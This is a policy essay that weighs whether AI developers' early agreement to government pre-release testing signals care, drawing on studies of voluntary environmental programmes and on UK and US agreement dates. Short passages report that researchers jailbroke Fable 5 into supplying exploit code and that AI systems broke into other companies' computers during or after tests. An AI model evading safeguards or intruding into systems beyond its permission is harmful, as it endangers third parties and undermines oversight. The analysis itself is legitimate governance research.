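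Members also improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis, they improved significantly more slowly. A stricter analysis, which compares each firm with itself over time, gave a similar but statistically insignificant result. It relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it can't establish whether the programme did harm. The main weakness is the emissions measure, because King and Lenox had to estimate the size of many plants, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully.

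The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The pace of reduction increased after 1990 among non-members but not among members, perhaps because the programme drew attention to companies outside it. King and Lenox also describe how such a programme can act as a "smoke screen". A common code makes companies look alike, whereas their different responses to public pressure would otherwise help outsiders tell them apart. Signalling theory predicts this pooling, except that here the companies arranged it together.

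According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the criticism by saying it had replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

The trade association for American ski resorts launched the Sustainable Slopes programme in 2000, in partnership with federal and state agencies. *Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) compared western ski areas that had joined with others that hadn't. Participants were more likely to score poorly on an environmental scorecard compiled by conservation groups, High Country News reported in *Ski areas green image not backed by action*. The programme had no outside oversight, specific performance standards or penalties. Rivera and De Leon also criticised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Forest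 Service for lending it credibility, according to Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry’s Voluntary Environmental Program*.

The result depends on whether the scorecard is fair. In the Los Angeles Times article *In certain surveys on ski resorts, it's not easy being green*, a resort that environmental groups had given an F objected that their grading penalised all development, even staff housing that reduced traffic. If growing resorts are also more likely to join voluntary programmes, such grades would make participants look worse than they are.

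### A programme with outside audits

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and facilities had to renew their certification every year through another audit. A facility could declare itself compliant without an outside audit, but the standard's sponsor strongly discouraged this.

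Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility was violating air pollution rules. Like Delmas and Montes-Sancho, they first modelled which facilities would join, using past violations, inspections, emissions and other characteristics. They estimated that certification reduced the share of time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

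An outsider would have seen little difference between the two groups, because certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of four days a year. (Even these averages are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, 96% of which was uncertified.) If the estimated effect is right, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance nearly 19% of the time without the programme. ISO 14001 therefore seems to have attracted facilities with more problems than average and brought them up to the average. The programme may have worked well even though certification was almost no guide to which facilities complied better.

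Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. The predicted chance of certification was 1.8% for a facility that had complied half the time in 1995 and 1996, and about 1% for one that had always or never complied. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the best facilities may already have had a good reputation and that the worst may have found the cost too high. In the countersignalling model, too, only those in the middle signal.

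Because facilities chose whether to get certified, the accuracy of the 25-day estimate depends on how well the statistical model corrects for that choice. Timing is also a problem, since some facilities may have been certified late in the two-year period. The study also lacked data on which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined.

### How regulators treated volunteers

The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. Self-reporting is a more demanding signal than signing a charter because the company has to look for its own violations and give the regulator evidence of them.

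*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators moved enforcement away from companies that reported their own violations. Those companies then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the companies had deserved the lighter treatment.

In an earlier version of the research, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), Toffel and Short separated facilities covered by the Clean Air Act according to their past records. Facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution after committing to police themselves, and regulators scrutinised them less, which the researchers call an "inspection holiday". They found no such evidence of improvement or lighter scrutiny among facilities with poor records. Regulators apparently considered self-reporting together with what they already knew about a facility.

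Reduced inspection makes the effect on compliance harder to measure. Inspectors will catch fewer violations at a plant they visit less often, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. Abnormal releases are a better measure in this respect, provided plants report them honestly.

The violations that companies reported were also mostly small. *Big field, small potatoes* found that they were more often about paperwork, and less often about emissions, than the violations the EPA found through its usual enforcement. A company could therefore report a trivial violation in the hope that inspectors would not look for a serious one. That would make self-reporting easy for a careless company, and so a weaker signal that a company is careful.

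Other agencies openly reward companies that volunteer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts companies in its Voluntary Protection Program from routine inspections, but only if they have comprehensive safety management and low injury rates. The EPA once shielded livestock feedlots from enforcement if they took part in a study of their air emissions. Innes and Sam (2008) list lighter scrutiny among the possible reasons companies volunteer to reduce pollution.

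Such rewards bring in more members, but Toffel and Short argue that regulators who make joining easy and attractive often destroy the value of membership as a signal. Also requiring a good record, as the safety agency does, makes it harder for a careless company to get the reward.

### When joining was informative

The programmes differed in who checked on members and what happened to those that fell short.

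| Programme | Who checked | Penalty for falling short | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Challenge | Energy Department reviewed members' own reports | None | Better if they joined early, worse if late |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Members themselves | Expulsion, never used | Slightly dirtier |
| Sustainable Slopes | Nobody outside | None | Worse grades |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors, every year | No clear one | About the same, after apparent improvement |
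| EPA Audit Policy | Government inspectors | Legal penalties, reduced for self-reporting | Improved, mainly those with clean records |

In most of these cases, membership alone was a weak or misleading sign of quality. The evidence that joining early is a good sign comes mainly from the utilities, with support from the hospitals. Responsible Care is a counterexample, because membership came with membership of the trade association, and a company that joined early may already have belonged to the association. A joining date is more informative when a company decides separately to join and can't yet rely on other members to give the programme a good reputation.

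The evidence that outside checks improve members' behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they make membership a reliable signal. Plant managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that audits helped prevent members from shirking. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that Short's work on self-policing similarly found that regulators did more good by watching companies than by warning them. In the long run, audits should also improve the signal, because companies that won't do the work have less reason to join, but ISO 14001's small difference suggests that this had not happened by 2001.

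None of the studies tested sanctions by adding them to one group and not another. King and Lenox base their argument for sanctions on a comparison with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. According to the researcher Joseph Rees, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute, which twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the commission. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that a programme may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who can investigate individual companies and have no stake in protecting them. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King likewise says that effective programmes combine outside discipline with clear and impartial evaluation.

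### What fails to carry over to AI developers

Each of the five programmes had many non-members, so researchers could compare them with members. That comparison is no longer possible once nearly every large developer gives access for government testing. Potoski and Prakash observe that when everyone belongs to a club, membership does little to distinguish the better members. The studies therefore suggest where to look for remaining differences, such as the date of joining, but they can't show how large those differences are when membership is nearly universal.

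There are also too few frontier developers for this kind of statistical analysis. Suppose that five of ten developers are careful and that five of the ten joined early. Even if care had nothing to do with timing, at least four of the five early joiners would be careful about 10% of the time. Researchers who found four careful companies among the early joiners therefore couldn't rule out luck, let alone separate the effects of care, political pressure and company size, as Delmas and Montes-Sancho tried to do with 132 utilities.

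AI developers also have no agreed equivalent of toxic emissions, which plants must report every year in the same units. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because the data don't exist. They also left chemical accidents out of their measure because they are too rare to reveal much about one company. The most serious harms that government testers look for in AI models are rarer still, so a developer could be careless for years without causing one.

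AI developers also change faster than utilities did. A power station that fitted scrubbers in 1994 still had them in 2000, so outsiders could infer something about a utility's later conduct from its early investment. An AI developer replaces its product every few months, and may change its safeguards and testing schedule each time. Joining early may therefore be useful evidence of a developer's conduct for a much shorter time. On the other hand, outsiders can observe more of a developer's conduct from frequent releases than from a single signature on a charter.

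AI developers that join government testing also make a different commitment from the utilities that joined the Climate Challenge. Each utility promised to do something about its emissions, and an outsider could ask whether it had done so. A developer promises only to give testers access, so it can keep its promise fully and still ignore what they find.

The pollution programmes also operated alongside binding law. Potoski and Prakash say that ISO 14001 might not work if mandatory rules were weaker. An inspection holiday is worth having only where inspections are compulsory. Government testing of AI models is voluntary, so a government that wants to reward developers for taking part has to offer something other than an inspection holiday.

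The nuclear industry resembles frontier AI more closely in some ways, because it has few companies and its accidents are rare but terrible. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, which made it easier for them to share information and criticise each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have less reason to do either.

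## Who gave access, and when

To learn anything from when a developer joined, outsiders need to know which developers gave access first and whether nearly all eventually did. The order in which developers joined differs between Britain and the United States. A developer marked "unknown" in the table below may have given access without announcing it, or may never have been asked, so the label does not imply a refusal.

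| Developer | First known pre-release access for the UK institute | First announced UK agreement | Agreement with the US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2024, by press reports | December 2025 | 5 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | February 2025 | 29 August 2024 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | By September 2024 | 29 August 2024 |
| Microsoft | Unknown | May 2026 | 5 May 2026 |
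| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | 5 May 2026 |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unsigned on 23 June 2026, unknown since |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Early tests in Britain

The UK institute was testing models within about three months of the Bletchley summit. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, relayed a Financial Times report that the companies taking part wanted the institute to move faster, and wanted to know how long the tests would last and what would happen if it found a fault. A government spokesperson replied that testing was already under way, and described pre-deployment access as one of the main things companies had agreed to at the summit. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". Both described a firmer promise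 than the one in the Bletchley policy paper.

Press reports that month said the institute was testing Google's Gemini Ultra before its release. Gale's account doesn't name a model, so Google's date is the least certain in the table. The date fits a report, repeated by Computer Weekly in May 2024, that three of the four major developers had not yet opened their models to pre-deployment testing, which implies that one had.

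Anthropic announced in June 2024 that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In September OpenAI announced that it had agreements with the British and American institutes and had given them early access to a version of its o1 model.

*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, one of them OpenAI's. Officials said that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading", and that they now wanted to work with more companies. The total is hard to interpret because it may include models already on sale, which the institute could have tested without permission, and because it doesn't show how many came from each developer.

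In Britain, access often came before any published agreement. Anthropic's agreement with the British government dates from February 2025, eight months after the first known test of an unreleased Anthropic model. For Google DeepMind, the gap was nearly two years. Dating cooperation from the announcement of an agreement would therefore place its start much too late for both companies.

### Twenty months apart in the United States

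The American record consists mainly of agreements, because the US centre publishes little about individual tests. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding under which the centre would receive major new models before and after release. The centre would also research with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the UK institute.

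Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed the next agreements on 5 May 2026. The Trump administration had kept and revised the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that, according to a spokesperson, both were ongoing under updated memoranda. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced its American agreement together with a British one. The British agreement covers research on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

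For 20 months, from August 2024 to May 2026, two of the leading American developers had a formal agreement with the US centre and the others, as far as the public knew, did not. During that period, participation could have worked as a signal in Spence's sense.

The division may have been less sharp in practice. The centre had completed about 40 evaluations before it announced the three new agreements, which NIST described as "expanded" collaborations. Google, Microsoft or xAI may have shared models informally before signing, as Google seems to have done in Britain. An agreement also doesn't guarantee that a developer will hand over every later model in time for testing.

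### Meta, Amazon and Nvidia

By June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, according to New York Times reporting that Singh cited in Reuters on 23 June. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April, and the administration was pressing it to submit its models. Meta replied that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described the talks between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department as tense.

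Neither Meta nor the centre seems to have announced a signature since. In October, Meta released two more capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reported that Meta, by its own assessment, could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. It is unclear whether any government tested the models before their release.

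Meta has reportedly accepted a different arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers could submit their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to anyone else. The White House went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. If so, every large American developer at the meeting has now accepted some form of pre-release review in principle, including Meta, the only one without an agreement in June.

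That isn't enough to fill in Meta's row, because the framework is separate from the US centre's agreements and a mix of administration officials will run the reviews. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the companies as reviewing a draft that they could later choose whether to follow. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check what Meta agreed to do or whether it has done it.

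Neither Amazon nor Nvidia has a publicly known agreement with the US centre, though both made the Seoul commitments and Amazon was one of the companies named at Bletchley. The June reports called Meta the *only* major developer outside the arrangement, so the officials behind them presumably didn't count Amazon and Nvidia as major developers. Alternatively, one or both may have signed privately. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

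### How close to universal

Whether uptake is "near-universal" depends on which companies one counts. Five developers have publicly known agreements with the US centre. They make up:

- five of the six American developers that usually count as leading (Meta is the sixth)
- five of the nine American companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024
- five of the twenty companies, from all countries, that had made them by February 2025.

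The premise of near-universal testing has therefore been true only since May 2026, and only of the companies most people associate with frontier AI in America, not of frontier developers as a whole.

Chinese developers are the largest group outside these arrangements. The US centre tests their models once they are public. It has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the centre didn't need Z.ai's help. Under its previous name, Zhipu AI, the company made the same commitments at Seoul as OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre's mandate nevertheless counts Chinese models among the "adversary" systems it is to examine for backdoors and foreign influence.

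Such a test can reveal a lot about a model but almost nothing about its developer's willingness to give testers access. Z.ai hasn't given the centre access before release, but an outsider can't infer much from that, because a careful Chinese company would have obvious reasons not to hand an unreleased model to a foreign government that regards it as an adversary.

Smaller Western companies, including Mistral AI, Cohere, IBM and Inflection AI, also have no known American agreement, though all four made the Seoul commitments. Some may never have received an invitation. Axios found that companies the White House hadn't invited in August still didn't know what the framework contained, and Semafor pointed out that this would make it harder for them to decide whether to opt in. Accounts of the meeting differ on how exclusive it was. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies attended,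 while a source told Nolan that only a handful of firms were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

The new framework may exclude open-weight models, whoever makes them. Reports suggest that it covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, although one of Nolan's sources said officials hadn't clearly defined either of those conditions. Companies that release open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

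This exclusion is odd from a safety point of view. A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model after launch can repair or withdraw it, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore at least as useful for open-weight models. The exclusion also means that an open-weight developer's absence from the framework is not a refusal. Careful and careless open-weight developers are both absent, so absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of carelessness.

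### Does an early date show care?

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily signed with the US centre when their main rivals had not. The simplest explanation is that they were more willing than the others to let outsiders look for faults in their models. In the illustrative figures used earlier, an observer's confidence that a developer was careful rose from 50% to 75% if the developer joined early.

Google's dates are hard to reconcile with that reading. Google was probably the first developer to let the UK institute test an unreleased model, and British officials named it among the developers that had come forward by November 2024. Yet it signed with the US centre 20 months after Anthropic and OpenAI. Google can't have been both unusually careful and unusually careless, so something other than care must have affected at least one of the dates. In the earlier illustration, 60% of careful developers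 and 20% of careless ones joined early, 38% and 70% joined late, and the rest refused. If the two dates were independent, an early date in one country and a late one in the other would together raise confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to about 62%. The early date alone would raise it to 75%, and the late date alone would lower it to 35%.

There are several other explanations for the dates, and the record counts against some of them more than others.

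A developer might join early because it has good relations with the officials who run the tests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which could explain, without reference to safety, why Google joined early in Britain and late in America. In the United States, relations with government have not reliably predicted who takes part. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, after the company resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic nevertheless has a renegotiated agreement with the US centre. The administration had reportedly just pushed out the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

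Other companies were on better terms with the Pentagon. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services among those that had signed agreements with the Pentagon. Nvidia and Amazon still have no known testing agreement. So in 2026 a company could be in open conflict with one part of the government while letting another test its models, or work with the military without being known to offer any models for testing.

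This evidence covers only who stayed in under the Trump administration, whereas Anthropic joined under the Biden administration, long before the dispute. According to the 2024 announcement, the agreements built on President Biden's executive order and on earlier promises by leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been closer to his administration than their rivals were, but nothing in the announcement shows it.

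Testers want the most capable models, so a company that doesn't make one has little to show them. This probably accounts for some of Microsoft's delay, since in 2024 it relied mainly on OpenAI's models, and perhaps for some of xAI's, since xAI was only a year old. It may also be why Amazon and Nvidia are missing. The June 2026 order makes capability a formal criterion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered", using a classified measure of their hacking ability. A developer whose models fall below the threshold won't get a request, and outsiders won't know where the threshold is.

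This explanation doesn't work for Google, which had frontier models throughout the 20 months. It is also a weak excuse for Meta after April 2026, because the government evidently wanted to see Meta's models.

Lending an unreleased model to a government raises awkward contractual questions. The August framework, for example, was expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, insider risk and non-disclosure. Careful companies might take longer over these than careless ones, especially if they worry about someone stealing a version of the model that has no safeguards, while a company that intends to ignore the results can sign quickly. In February 2024, companies asked the UK institute how long tests would take and what would follow from them, which were reasonable questions for a careful company to ask.

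But Anthropic and OpenAI had settled the same kinds of questions by August 2024, and by June 2026 Meta's lawyers also had five rivals' agreements as precedents. Either a cautious company or a reluctant one would say it was "working through the details", so Meta's statement is weak evidence of which it is.

**Whom the institutes approached first.** A new testing body with few staff can't work with everyone, and might begin with the companies that seem most receptive. British officials said that developers "came forward", which suggests that the companies took the initiative, though officials who wanted more companies to join had a reason to describe the institute as attractive. In the United States the government has clearly done some of the choosing. It approached Meta by email in 2026. According to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), it let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic review and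 edit a draft of the framework in late July. (Semafor's sources said that these companies had yet to see the details on the morning of the August meeting. They may have meant the final version.)

If the institutes chose developers at random, or by how capable their models were, the order in which developers joined would give no information about how careful they were. If the institutes first approached the companies with the best safety reputations, the order would be correlated with care but would add little, because outsiders already knew those reputations. Someone who trusted Anthropic for its reputation, and then trusted it more because it had signed early, might be counting the same evidence twice.

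An early joining date is considerably weaker evidence that a developer is careful if the institutes decide even a moderate share of the dates. Suppose the institutes decide when a developer joins in half of cases, and that in those cases 40% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones join early. In the other half, the earlier figures of 60% and 20% apply. Overall, 50% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones then join early, so an early date raises confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to 62.5%, instead of to 75%.

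Nobody has published the information needed to measure this effect, such as a list of the developers the institutes approached, with dates and replies. Until someone does, the August 2024 signatures are modest evidence in favour of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the May 2026 signatures are very weak evidence against Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Meta's delay is more informative than the other developers' early agreements. By late June 2026, Meta had a model that the government wanted to test, it had received a direct request, and its five main rivals had signed. So the delay can't be explained by Meta having nothing to offer or nobody having asked. Legal caution could still explain it, as could an objection to particular terms that Meta hasn't made public. But a developer eager for outside testing would probably not have been the last of the six to agree.

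## What refusing cost and what granting bought

Careless developers will grant access alongside careful ones only if they have a reason to agree to tests they don't care about. That reason could be a penalty for refusing or a reward for agreeing, and both count towards D, the total gain from granting access. Politicians have proposed penalties and companies have proposed rewards, but it is much harder to find a developer that suffered for refusing or benefited from agreeing.

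### The call to name refusers

The earliest penalty on record was a threat of bad publicity. In April 2024, Politico reported that three developers, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had yet to give the UK institute pre-deployment access. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the story the following month. Its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), called on the government to disclose which models the institute had been unable to access, and why. If any developers had refused, the report said, the government "should name them and detail their justification for doing so".

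The MPs were responding to "suggestions" of refusals, which they qualified with "if true", but they considered that a refusal would break the agreement reached at Bletchley. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had told them that the companies agreed "to do pre-deployment testing of those models for the most extreme risks".

Besides names, the committee asked what the tests had involved and found, whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make changes when asked. Outsiders would have learned more about a developer's type from the last answer than from a list of participants, because a careless developer can easily let testers in and then ignore them. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, demanded more bluntly that the next government name any developers "who do not submit their models", as Rowe quoted him in *MPs on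 AI*. That group could include companies that nobody had asked.

The government never carried out the threat. The governing party changed in July 2024, and in January 2025 ministers replied that the institute was working with several developers but that they could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive, according to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*. They also planned to give the institute a statutory basis but keep its work with developers voluntary.

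Anthropic announced its first pre-release test by the institute within weeks of the MPs' report, and OpenAI followed in September. The pressure may have worked, but the institute's standard tests take one or two weeks and need preparation, so Anthropic may well have agreed before the report came out. Politico's story could have influenced both companies, or they may not have had a suitable model ready earlier. Meta faced the same publicity and still has no publicly known pre-release test by the UK institute.

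### Meta's delay

Two years later, the US government privately asked Meta to agree to AI reviews. The request became public because four people who knew about it talked to the New York Times (Mickle, Tan and Frenkel, *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*). Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesperson, called such approaches normal and "the very work CAISI is supposed to be doing". Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesperson, said the company shared the administration's goals and hoped to sign an agreement soon.

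Meta did not defend staying out. It could have argued that its own tests were good enough, or that such a small government body had little to teach it. Instead it presented itself as a future participant, which suggests that it expected an open refusal to be unpopular. But the statement did not commit Meta to anything, so the company could put off signing for a long time while still saying it hoped to.

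As far as is known, the delay brought Meta only some bad publicity and some tense conversations with officials. No one has reported that Meta lost a contract or had to withdraw Muse Spark. On 29 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was at the White House explaining the new voluntary accord to reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The delay may have hurt Meta in ways that outsiders can't see, for instance by making officials less receptive to it on some other matter. Meta may also have feared a larger penalty, because the government had shown less than two weeks before the story appeared that it could force an American developer to shut off a model.

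### OpenAI's proposed trade

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI told the White House in some detail what it thought companies should get for taking part. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership in which the government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate". In return, companies would get relief from state legislation on AI, of which he counted 781 proposed bills already that year. He suggested several further inducements:

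- an easier route to government contracts, including national security work
- strong protection for any information that companies shared
- classified intelligence about threats to their models
- protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) described OpenAI's request as an exchange of voluntary access to its models for relief from state rules. Fortune (2025) remarked that OpenAI had been loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two earlier.

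Lehane suggested that the Commerce Department could run the partnership, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and that it should check foreign models for back doors. In June the department renamed the institute and gave it that job, among others. The resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI caused the change, since the administration already favoured lighter regulation and worried about China.

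The main reward was not the White House's to give. As Lehane acknowledged in a footnote, overriding state law takes an act of Congress.

OpenAI then asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or entered into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. It made the request in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI already had an agreement with the US centre, so it would have qualified immediately.

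Under this proposal, a developer would have earned relief from state safety rules by signing, without having to pass a test or repair a flaw. A careless developer would probably have gained most, because those rules would otherwise have required it to change the most. Toffel and Short warned regulators against this kind of easy and attractive membership.

Lehane's best argument was that some tests require classified information and knowledge of national security that a state government doesn't have, so states should encourage developers to work with the agencies that do. This is reasonable if the aim is to get more models tested by competent people. But such encouragement would also have made participation almost useless as evidence that a developer was careful.

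Neither government had delivered this reward by the autumn of 2026. In September 2025, Newsom signed a frontier AI law that OpenAI had lobbied against. In June 2026, a bipartisan bill to temporarily override some state AI laws was still a discussion draft, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At the end of September 2026, Congress remained at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

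A company can still act on the hope of a reward. If it sees a 20% chance of relief from state law and values that relief at 10 units, the prospect is worth 2 units. That covers the careful developer's cost in the earlier example but not the careless developer's.

Government contracts were a more immediate reward. On 5 June 2026 Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But judging by the Pentagon's deals with Nvidia and Amazon and its dispute with Anthropic, a testing agreement does not seem to have been the condition for getting such work.

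### The order of 2 June 2026

Until June 2026, the American arrangements depended on individual agreements with the US centre. President Trump's executive order of 2 June added a second route. He had been due to sign a more extensive version on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

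The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer could use the framework to ask the government whether a model was powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

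Mickle and colleagues, like many others, wrote that the review takes place before public release. Under the order, the 30 days end earlier, when the model goes to selected organisations, such as banks or utilities, that want to strengthen their defences. A developer that waits the full 30 days and then gives those organisations a month with the model would release it to the public about two months after giving it to the government.

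The order also rules out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, a developer could therefore refuse without penalty. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Its analysts also said that participants might get closer cooperation on security from defence and civilian agencies, but could face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. These questions would be more awkward for a developer that had neglected these matters. Thieves could also target the sensitive details the government collected, which would worry a security-minded developer most.

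### Two participants, two restrictions

Anthropic had given the administration its new Fable 5 model for review. In mid-June, days after the model's launch, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, said that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specifics about the security concern, and that the company had to disable Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for every customer to comply. Mickle and colleagues reported that it had less than 90 minutes to do this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

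The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, not the government's own review. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbroken model identified weaknesses in software and, in one case, supplied code to exploit one.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said researchers at the US centre had tested the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

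OpenAI had also been cooperating with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic, and had let the White House preview the model's abilities. Two White House offices still asked it in late June to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but he complied and hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later.

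In June 2026, the two developers with the oldest American testing agreements faced restrictions, while Meta, which had no agreement, kept Muse Spark on the market. This is the best evidence against the idea that governments rewarded access and punished refusal.

The government seems to have reacted to what the models could do, regardless of what their developers had agreed to. A source told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because its capability was "Mythos-like". Muse Spark nearly matched the leading models of April, but nobody has reported comparable alarm about its hacking ability. No developer has refused access to a model as capable as Mythos 5, so nobody knows whether the government would have been harsher on one that did.

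Anthropic's cooperation may have got its models back sooner, since the US centre could test the repairs and vouch for them. But any company under such a ban would have had strong reason to submit its repairs for testing, even if it had never given the government access before. The quick recovery therefore doesn't show that giving the government access earlier had helped Anthropic.

Access may even have made it easier for the government to restrict OpenAI. Because officials had previewed GPT-5.6, they knew enough to ask for limits before the launch. A developer that foresees this has a new reason to refuse access, which is strongest for the company with the most capable model, however careful that company is. On the other hand, a limit before launch is less disruptive than a shutdown afterwards. OpenAI expected to wait a couple of weeks, whereas Anthropic had to switch off products its customers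 were already using. A developer that thinks the government will step in sooner or later may prefer that it do so before launch.

### The August framework

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework at the start of August. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during or after tests. Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the plan, and Anthropic was among the companies invited to the meeting on 4 August. Leading developers thus benefited from access to the people writing the rules, but this access was not limited to companies with testing agreements, since Meta and Nvidia also took part.

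The text remains unpublished, but people briefed on the meetings described some of its security terms for Axios' *Scoop*. During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

These terms would be harder for some developers to meet than for others. A company that already keeps its models in secure systems and logs every use has little to add, while a lax one might have to build such systems from scratch. That difference could make participation informative, but outsiders don't know exactly what the framework requires or which companies have met its terms, so they can't use it to tell developers apart.

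The framework covers only closed models, so a company could avoid review by releasing a model's weights to everyone, although few would give away their best product just for that.

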